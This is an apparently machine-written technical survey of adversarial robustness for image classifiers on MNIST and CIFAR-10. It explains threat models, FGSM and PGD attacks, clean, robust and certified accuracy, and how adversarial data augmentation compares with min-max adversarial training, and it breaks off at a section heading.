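# Min-max adversarial training and adversarial data augmentation as defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10

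## Threat model, benchmarks and the two defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered within a stated limit so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that barely visible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. Handwritten digits so noisy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly 51% of the time, but digits with adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large never were. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and testing a classifier on noisy images is a poor way to measure how it performs against an attacker.

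Two related defences train a model on altered images. Adversarial data augmentation adds these images to the ordinary training images. Min-max training searches at every training step for the most damaging alteration of each image and reduces the model's error on the altered image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave min-max training what became its standard form. Researchers have compared such defences mostly on small public image collections. One of these, CIFAR-10, accounts for 24 of the 37 results in a table in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). Much of the earliest work used MNIST, which is easier.

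### The images and the vocabulary of training

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits labelled from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28×28 grey pixels. An image is therefore 784 numbers between 0 and 255, which most researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. No writer contributed digits to both the training and the test images. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). According to its maintainer, Krizhevsky, it has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is 3,072 numbers.

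MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes, so random guessing is about 10% accurate on either. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a model that labels every image "cat" scores exactly 10%, and no change to the images can lower that score. A defence therefore deserves credit only for accuracy above 10%.

A classifier uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixel values into ten scores, one per class. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the scores are given the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%. The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with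 respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, using one small group of images, called a batch, at a time.

An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small steps.

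### What the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the model is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues insist on one partly because, without it, either no experiment could contradict the robustness claim or any experiment could.

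The goal on these two benchmarks is usually the least demanding one, any wrong class at all. (An attacker might instead want one particular wrong class, which is harder to get.) As for capabilities, the usual limit is on the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If δ is the list of changes, the rule reads

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

and the altered values must also stay within the range that a pixel can have. ε, the perturbation limit, caps how far each value moves. It puts no cap on how many values move, so an attacker may shift all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each in whichever direction hurts most.

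The usual limits are 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255. On the 0–1 scale, the CIFAR-10 limit is about 0.03, so MNIST's limit is nearly ten times as large. An attacker can change a CIFAR-10 pixel's red value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128, a shift that is hard to see. On MNIST, the attacker can shift a pixel by about 76 levels out of 255, enough to turn blank background clearly grey or fade full ink by almost a third. These changes are visible, but the digit remains readable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a limit of 0.25 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and noted that people read the results without difficulty.

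They justified such a large limit by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly binary. A pixel that starts at 0 can rise only to 0.3, and one that starts at 1 can fall only to 0.7, so a model that rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 would remove most of the perturbation. Rounding would not work on CIFAR-10, because its photographs use the whole range of values. MNIST is therefore an easy test, and success on it is weak evidence for success elsewhere.

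The limit stops making sense at 0.5. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker with a limit of 0.5 or more can turn every test image into the same uniformly grey square. Any answer the model gives for that square is right for only one of the ten classes, so its true accuracy under attack cannot exceed that class's share of the test set, roughly a tenth. Mądry and colleagues used this argument to show that the 70% accuracy Shaham and co-authors had reported at a limit of 0.7 was impossible. Shaham and co-authors had measured it with FGSM alone, which must have missed successful alterations that were available to an attacker.

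The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and uses other means, such as querying the model or training a substitute on similar data. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that different authors use the same term for different assumptions. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works. They also note that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse.

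Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the ℓ∞ limit has little to do with real attackers, and call this kind of threat model "highly limited". A person who wants to fool a camera can rotate the object or put a sticker on it, and an ℓ∞ guarantee covers neither. They still argue for using it because it is precise enough to work with, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands it may still fail under those conditions. A critic who fools a defended model with changes larger than its stated ε has learned something useful about the model, but has not broken the defence.

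### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' models reached 99.2% on MNIST and 95.2% on CIFAR-10.

The next figure of interest is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed perturbation, called here the true robust figure. Trying every perturbation is infeasible. Even if pixel values can only change in whole levels, a limit of 8 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, or about 10 to the power 3,780 versions of a single CIFAR-10 image. Random sampling does not help much. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find one directly.

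Researchers therefore bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. For the upper bound, they run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly, which is its robust accuracy under that attack. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains why this is only an upper bound. A successful attack proves that the model makes an error, but when an attack fails, a better one might have succeeded. A robust accuracy is therefore nearly useless unless the attack is named. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, and the lower figure is the tighter bound on its worst-case accuracy.

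Researchers bound robust accuracy from below by trying to prove, for each image, that the model's answer is correct and that no perturbation within the limit changes it. The share of images with a successful proof is the certified accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the same definition with a different measure of distance. A failed proof is inconclusive, because the image may still be safe. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) therefore treats certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy against any attack within the limit, including attacks not yet devised.

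Suppose a model classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, for a clean accuracy of 87%. An attack finds damaging perturbations for 370 of those 870, which leaves 500 and a robust accuracy of 50%. A proof method succeeds on 380, for a certified accuracy of 38%. That leaves 120 images that the attack could not break and the proof method could not certify. If 50 of them do have a damaging perturbation, the true robust accuracy is 45%. In practice that number is unknown, and the results show only that the true robust accuracy is between 38% and 50%. Stronger attacks can lower the upper bound and better proofs can raise the lower one, even though the model hasn't changed.

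### The two defences

Adversarial data augmentation trains a model on ordinary images together with adversarially altered ones that keep their original labels. It extends the common practice of adding shifted or mirrored copies of training images to make the training set more varied. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike shifted images, which are likely to occur in the test set, adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally and are added because they expose a flaw in the model. The adversarial images may be made in advance, taken from other models, or generated anew for each batch.

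Min-max training starts from the threat model instead. It looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the training images when each image has the allowed perturbation that raises the current model's loss the most. The inner maximisation searches for these perturbations with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights using the perturbations found. If the search were perfect and the resulting loss tiny, no allowed perturbation could fool the model on those images, whatever method the attacker used. In practice, the search is usually done with PGD, which can miss the worst perturbation.

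Three choices separate the defences, and they are more informative than the names.

The gradients used to make adversarial examples can come from a frozen model, another model, or the current version of the model being trained. Adversarial examples transfer between networks, but often weakly. Szegedy and colleagues made examples that fooled one small MNIST network every time, but a slightly larger network of the same type misclassified only 6.6% of them. A fixed set of examples has a similar problem because the model keeps changing during training. Min-max training and some forms of augmentation avoid this by always using the current model.

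Each step of the search for the worst perturbation requires one extra gradient computation per image. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, which takes considerably more computing time than a single step. The extra steps bring the search closer to the worst perturbation.

The two defences differ in which images count in the loss. Augmentation includes both unaltered and altered images, which Goodfellow and colleagues weighted equally, while min-max training includes only the worst version found of each image. The loss on the unaltered image is still a lower bound on the highest loss in the allowed region, because "no change" is an allowed perturbation.

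Many methods fall between adversarial data augmentation and min-max adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the ordinary data, as augmentation does, but made them with a computationally intensive search of many steps. Huang and co-authors, and Shaham and co-authors, stated a min-max objective before Mądry and colleagues did, but searched with a single step. Bai and colleagues describe methods that begin with a weak search and strengthen it during training. They also describe TRADES, which adds the loss on the ordinary image to a penalty for predictions that differ between that image and its altered copy. Even the simplest case is debatable, because Mądry and colleagues show that replacing every training image with its FGSM version amounts to min-max training with the loss treated as a linear function of the pixels.

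Researchers call nearly all of this "adversarial training". Goodfellow and colleagues used the phrase for their equal mixture of ordinary and one-step adversarial images. Bai and colleagues say that adversarial training "simply augments training data with adversarial examples", and in the same paragraph they describe its objective as a min-max problem. They later call the PGD version the standard one. Readers therefore have to check a paper's loss and attack settings to find out which defence its results concern.

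"Adversarial data augmentation" has a second meaning. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, use the term for a method of preparing a model for data from a new source, such as digits in an unfamiliar style. They too add examples that are hard for the current model, but they measure each new example's closeness to the original by the model's internal features and judge success by accuracy on data from the new source. They do not consider an attacker with a pixel limit, so their results are not evidence about robustness to one.

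## Finding the most damaging perturbation

Both defences need altered images to train on, and anyone who tests the finished model needs an attack. Training and testing pose the same search problem. Hold the model's weights θ fixed, take an image x with its correct label y, and look for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Finding the most damaging perturbation is the inner maximisation of min-max training. Finding the exact maximum for a neural network takes a great deal of computation, so researchers usually approximate it. For a linear classifier, the exact solution takes only arithmetic, and the two standard attacks on neural networks, FGSM and PGD, both build on that solution.

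### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, +1 and −1, computes a score w·x + b by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant b. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, the sum of wᵢδᵢ over all pixels. Each pixel contributes to this sum independently, so an attacker can choose the best change for each one separately. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then reduces the score by ε|wᵢ|, for a total drop of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

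For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and no constant gives the two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.4) a score of 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. The correct label is +1. With a limit of ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the first pixel to 0.5 and raises the second to 0.5, which reduces the score to 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The drop of 0.3 equals 0.1 × (2 + 1), as the formula predicts. For an image labelled +1, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + e^(−score)), so it rises from 0.371 to 0.474.

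The classifier still answers correctly. No other perturbation within the limit does more damage, so this one calculation proves that the classifier is right on every allowed version of the image. An attacker would need an ε above 0.8/3, or about 0.27, to change the answer.

For either label, the loss at the worst perturbation is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). The version printed by Goodfellow and colleagues is right only for the label +1. If a perturbation would push a pixel outside the valid range, the pixel stops at the edge of that range, and the score drops slightly less.

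The damage grows with the number of pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the score drops by ε × m × n. In the example, m is 1.5 and n is 2. With MNIST's 784 pixels and the same m, the score would drop by 0.1 × 1.5 × 784, or about 118, even though each pixel moves no further than before. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by this effect, in which many changes, each too small to notice, push the score in the same direction and add up. The argument assumes that the average size of the weights stays about the same as images get larger.

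"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to distinguish MNIST's 3s from its 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of the altered ones at ε = 0.25. No other perturbation within that limit could have raised the loss further. The perturbation is a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, the signs of the weights, which a person would not readily connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

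### One step along the gradient

The loss of a neural network is a curved function of the pixels, so the linear solution does not apply directly. The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the image:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x. The first term on the right does not depend on δ. What remains is to make g·δ as large as possible, which is the linear problem again with g in place of w. The solution is δ = ε sign(g), so the altered image is

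x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

FGSM requires one gradient computation. It uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a pixel with almost no influence on the loss changes by as much as the most influential one. The ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the loss is (−0.62, 0.31). FGSM therefore lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which matches the exact answer found above. The loss rises by 0.103, slightly more than the linear approximation of 0.1 × (0.62 + 0.31) = 0.093, because the logistic loss is curved.

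There is no such assurance for a network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for the method to work, because their designers build them largely from linear pieces to make them easier to train. They tested a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also moved an image of a single digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten class scores, which changed in visibly straight segments.

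The approximation gets worse over longer distances. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues measured 32.7% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, but only 4.1% under seven steps of PGD with the same limit. FGSM had therefore failed to find an allowed perturbation that would fool the network for more than a quarter of the test images, although one existed.

FGSM can overshoot the most damaging perturbation. Suppose the loss rises as one pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and falls beyond that. With a limit of 0.3, FGSM jumps straight to 0.8, well past the peak, where the loss may even be lower than at the start. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports something similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Accuracy under FGSM hardly changed as ε was raised to 32 on the 0–255 scale, although a larger ε allows every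 perturbation that a smaller one does and more.

### Random noise instead of a gradient

Random perturbations need no gradient and take almost no computation, but training on them does little, for reasons the linear classifier illustrates. In the two-pixel example, shifting each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random changes the score by +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 or −0.3 with equal probability. The average change is zero, half the draws make the image easier to classify, and only one in four is the worst perturbation. With 784 pixels and no zero weights, the chance of drawing the worst perturbation is one in 2 to the power 784, or about one in 10 to the power 236.

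Random shifts of ±ε mostly cancel each other out, so if all n weights have the same size m, they typically change the score by only about ε × m × √n. The worst perturbation changes it by ε × m × n. This is √n times as much as a typical random perturbation, or 28 times on MNIST and about 55 times on CIFAR-10.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random and FGSM perturbations on MNIST, using maxout networks attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.25. The error rate was 89.4% without any altered images in training. Adding +ε or −ε at random to each pixel during training gave 86.2%, adding a random amount between −ε and ε gave 90.4%, and training with FGSM images gave 17.9%. All three kinds of perturbation had the same size limit, so the difference comes from how they were chosen. The results are fair evidence against random noise but weaker evidence for FGSM training, because the test used the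 same attack as the training, and networks that learn to withstand FGSM can remain defenceless against PGD.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

A natural way to improve FGSM is to take smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this under the name "basic iterative method", starting from the unaltered image. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point instead. The procedure is known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Since the attacker wants to increase the loss, the "descent" is on the negative of the loss.

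1. Add to each pixel a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current, already altered image.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step size α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. If a pixel has left the valid range (0 to 1, or 0 to 255), clip it to the nearest end of that range.
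6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. If there is computing time left, restart from a new random point, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

Each round computes xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π stands for the projection and clipping. Under an ℓ∞ limit, both operations act on each pixel separately, so they take very little compute.

In the two-pixel example with α = 0.04, the procedure might start at (0.65, 0.38). The first pixel should go down and the second up, so the next three points are (0.61, 0.42), (0.57, 0.46) and (0.53, 0.50). A fourth step would give (0.49, 0.54), but both values are more than 0.1 from the originals, so the projection returns them to (0.50, 0.50). This is again the exact answer, and further steps don't change it. On a network, the signs of the gradient can change between steps, and the extra computation lets the procedure follow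 those changes.

Different random starts can lead to different peaks in the loss, so restarts give the attacker several attempts. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that a model trained with a fixed starting point may end up with a loss that is nearly flat exactly at the training images and steep right next to them. A gradient computed at the unaltered image would then be a poor guide, and a random start guards against this.

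Clipping the altered image to the valid pixel range is easy to forget. The short PGD routine in the same tutorial limits the perturbation to ±ε but omits this step. On MNIST, where most of the background is at 0, the attack can then produce pixels that the threat model does not allow, such as ones with a brightness of −0.1. Without clipping, the reported robust accuracy may be lower than a legitimate attack with the same settings would give.

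The attacker can also replace the loss in step 2. A common alternative to cross-entropy is the CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which depends on the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score of a wrong one. The choice made little difference for the model in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *MNIST challenge* (2017), a public contest to break one of their trained networks. There, 100 steps of PGD left 92.52% accuracy with cross-entropy and 93.04% with the CW loss. Under FGSM, the model in their *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) scored 55.55% with cross-entropy and 54.92% with the CW loss. Cross-entropy gave the slightly stronger attack in the first case and the CW loss in the second, so it is worth testing with both.

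### Step size and number of steps

An attack can change a pixel by at most the number of steps times the step size. If that product is smaller than ε, an attack that starts at the unaltered image never reaches the edge of the allowed region, whatever the gradients are. In the two-pixel example, five steps of 0.01 end at (0.55, 0.45), where the score is 0.65. The attack has done half the possible damage and has in effect tested a limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of 0.5 would change a pixel by at most 3.5 of the 8 allowed levels, so reporting the result as robust accuracy at ε = 8 would be misleading.

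Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 on the 0–255 scale. They set the number of steps by a rule of thumb, the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, so that a pixel could just reach the edge of the allowed range. The default settings in the attack library Torchattacks are close to those that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | ε | Steps × step size | Longest travel | Travel ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
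| Kurakin and colleagues, rule applied to ε = 8 | 8 | 10 × 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 7 × 2 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 20 × 2 | 40 | 5 |
| Torchattacks, default on the 0–255 scale | 8 | 10 × 2 | 20 | 2.5 |

A random start makes the requirement stricter, because a pixel may start at the wrong edge of the allowed interval and have to cross its full width of 2ε. On CIFAR-10 that width is 16 levels, but seven steps of 2 cover only 14, so about one pixel in eight starts too far from the correct edge to reach it. On MNIST the full interval would be 0.6 wide, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. However, most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so the valid pixel range reduces their interval to about 0.3, which 40 steps can cross.

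Steps can also be too large. The sign discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel near a peak in the loss keeps moving by α and jumps back and forth across it, and α determines how close it can get. At the extreme, a single step of size ε from the unaltered image is FGSM. Goldstein, Ni and colleagues (2019) describe iterative attacks without restarts as highly sensitive to the step size and poor at exploring the allowed region. They propose drawing the step size at random, and report better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

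Attacks with more steps and restarts find more damaging perturbations. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. On their MNIST network, robust accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100. Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps to 89.3%. The last attack needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 40 for a single 40-step run, and makes the network misclassify about 390 more of the 10,000 test images.

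With a smaller ε, a stronger attack may cause few additional errors. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trained and tested an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where 20 steps of PGD from the unaltered image gave an error rate of about 2.8%. The rate stayed between 2.84% and 2.86% when the number of steps was doubled, and when the steps were then also made five times larger or a random start was added. According to the tutorial, this is because most perturbations had already reached the edge of the allowed region.

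Because results depend this much on the settings, a robust accuracy "under PGD" is incomplete without ε, the step size, and the numbers of steps and restarts. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) ask researchers to report the library version along with every setting, because a high score may come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack.

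### Does PGD find the maximum?

Small uphill steps lead to a local maximum, a point where no small change raises the loss further. A network's loss has many such points, and one of them might be far higher than the rest. If so, a single run of PGD would not reliably find the worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore examined how the loss varies within the allowed region.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, on networks with ordinary training and on networks trained with PGD. For each image, it started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

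The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as points picked at random in the region, and the perturbations were nearly orthogonal. Yet the final losses for a given image were close together, without outliers. They were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the others. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

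Some of the damaging perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the unaltered image (their inner product with it was negative). FGSM cannot find such perturbations because it uses only that gradient. The agreement between perturbation and gradient also weakened as the perturbations grew, which fits the gap between FGSM and PGD at ε = 8.

If almost every start leads to nearly the same loss, one PGD run is a reasonable approximation of the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly better maxima than PGD. A model robust to PGD would then be robust to all such "first-order" attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses gradients, so they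 regarded first-order attacks as the realistic ones.

The experiment gives the conjecture only limited support, because it compared PGD runs with one another and never with the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher values may exist. Random starts cannot reliably rule them out. If the starting points that lead to a higher peak make up a millionth of the region, 100,000 random starts have about a 90% chance of missing all of them. A millionth is a large share in so many dimensions. A box that spans 99% of the allowed interval for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values takes up only about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the region.

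Similar final losses can fall on both sides of the point at which the model's classification changes. This probably explains why restarts help on MNIST even though the losses are concentrated. In *MNIST challenge*, accuracy was 92.52% after one run of 100 steps and 89.62% after 50 runs, so about 290 images were misclassified only after further runs. Testing that model with a single run would therefore overstate its robustness by at least 2.9 percentage points.

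Results from other attacks provide a modest test of the conjecture. Mądry and colleagues measured 94.0% accuracy on their MNIST network after 40 steps with the CW loss, which made it a slightly weaker attack than ordinary PGD, at 93.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the CW loss and 45.8% after 20 ordinary PGD steps. Later attacks beat plain PGD, but the best entry against the MNIST challenge model, from August 2021, lowered accuracy only from 89.62% to 88.00%. These results all concern networks with informative gradients. If a model's gradients are close to zero or point in useless directions, PGD can fail from every start even when damaging perturbations exist.

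## Adding adversarial examples to the training data

Adversarial data augmentation uses the images that FGSM, PGD or another attack produces as extra training data. If x is an image with label y, θ the model's weights and x′ the altered copy, it minimises the average over the training set of

α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L(θ, x′, y).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to the unaltered image. At α = 1 this is ordinary training, and at α = 0 the model trains only on altered images. The results depend heavily on which model the attack used to make x′, which the formula doesn't specify.

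### A pool of examples beside the training set

Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and mixed it with the MNIST training set throughout training. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with new examples, so an example could stay in use for a while after the weights it was made for had changed. The method falls between using a fixed set of adversarial examples and making new ones for every batch.

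"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compares training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding the cases a model gets wrong and training again with more emphasis on them. Ordinary augmentation draws its shifts and distortions from the same distribution throughout training, whereas adversarial examples are chosen to exploit the model's current weaknesses.

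To make each example, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network assign it a chosen wrong class. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that class, and repeated this with different weightings. The resulting examples have no common ε. The search also takes so much computation that, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, extensive experiments were difficult.

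The network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Its test error on unaltered digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. These results show that training on adversarial examples reduced overfitting, but they do not measure robustness.

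Altered images explain at most part of the improvement that Szegedy and colleagues reported. They also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, kept a separate pool of examples for each layer, and used each pool to train the layers above it. They saw an improvement only when they did this, and examples for the higher layers seemed considerably more useful than altered pixels.

### Fresh FGSM examples for every batch

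FGSM made it practical to create new adversarial examples for every batch. At each training step, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM on the current weights to make x′, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, and then adjusted the weights to reduce the combined loss. They used α = 0.5 throughout, which was their first guess, and did not try other values because it worked well enough.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the loss is 0.371 on the unaltered image and 0.474 on the altered one, so training with α = 0.5 would reduce their average, about 0.42.

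The weight update treats x′ as a constant, although changing the weights would also change the attack. This is hard to avoid because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient can't account for how the attack would change. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother perturbations that avoid this problem, such as small rotations of the image towards the gradient. These reduced overfitting much less than the sign-based perturbations did, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify correctly.

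For a linear classifier, the attack lowers the score by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so training on altered images resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training instead subtracts the penalty from the score, inside the loss. Once the model classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, the loss is nearly flat and the penalty has almost no effect, whereas L1 weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. On the MNIST maxout networks, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the training error above 5%.

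Adding adversarial examples to the training data of a maxout network that already used dropout cut its error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 MNIST test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial examples, the larger network overfitted slightly, with an error of 1.14%. With them, its error averaged 0.782% over five training runs, about 36 fewer mistakes. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% reached by the best earlier method. They chose how long to train by watching the error on adversarial validation images, which was still changing after the error on ordinary ones had levelled off.

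This training had a much larger effect on robustness, cutting the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% in the earlier comparison with random noise. The defended network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the altered digits it misclassified.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples made on the other. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the original, and the original misclassified 40.9% of those made on the defended network. Attacking the defended network directly produced a slightly lower error of 17.9%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so even this small difference suggests that FGSM was missing damaging perturbations of the defended network.

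*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports a much wider gap in accuracy between attacks. They trained an MNIST network for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training images) on FGSM examples, each with a small random step before the gradient step. The network classified more than 90% of test images correctly under the attack it had trained on, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Generating new examples during training therefore isn't enough if the attack used is weak.

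### Mixed batches and random perturbation sizes

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, adapted the method to ImageNet. Their recipe replaces some of the images in a batch instead of adding an altered copy of every image. If m is the batch size, k the number of altered images and λ the weight of an altered image relative to an unaltered one, the loss is

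[Σ L(unaltered images) + λ Σ L(altered images)] ÷ [(m − k) + λk].

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used batches of m = 32 images, altered k = 16 of them, and gave each altered image a weight of λ = 0.3 relative to an unaltered one. The altered images therefore make up half the batch but carry only 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight, compared with half in Goodfellow and colleagues' loss. Each batch also contains only one version of each image, either the original or the altered copy.

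Mixing ordinary and altered images in each batch mattered because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales its internal values by their average and spread over the current batch. If a batch contained only altered images, the rescaling would fit those and not the ordinary ones.

Networks trained with a fixed perturbation size ε became robust only to perturbations of that size, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, with small values more likely than large ones. Training only on unaltered images for the first 10,000 steps did little harm, but waiting longer to add adversarial examples reduced accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%.

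"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" added adversarial examples to the training data of an ImageNet classifier, using a one-step attack that moves each image towards the class the model considers least likely. The attack doesn't use the correct label, which can leak into the altered image and inflate the measured robustness. At ε = 8, this training raised accuracy under the same attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. Under the iterative version of the attack, however, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Training on iterative examples didn't help, and the paper suggests that robustness to such attacks might need much larger models.

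These results come from a far harder task than MNIST or CIFAR-10, so they are more useful as a guide to the training recipe than to the scores a builder should expect. On the two smaller benchmarks, Huang and co-authors had replaced whole batches with adversarial examples, which did not reduce clean accuracy, according to Kurakin and colleagues.

Training on adversarial examples improved clean accuracy on MNIST but slightly reduced it on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that this happens because the altered images make the training data harder to fit. This helps a model that overfits, as large networks do on MNIST, but hurts one that already makes many errors on its training images, as good ImageNet models did at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues' gain in clean accuracy on MNIST is therefore a poor predictor of results on harder datasets.

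### Examples from frozen models

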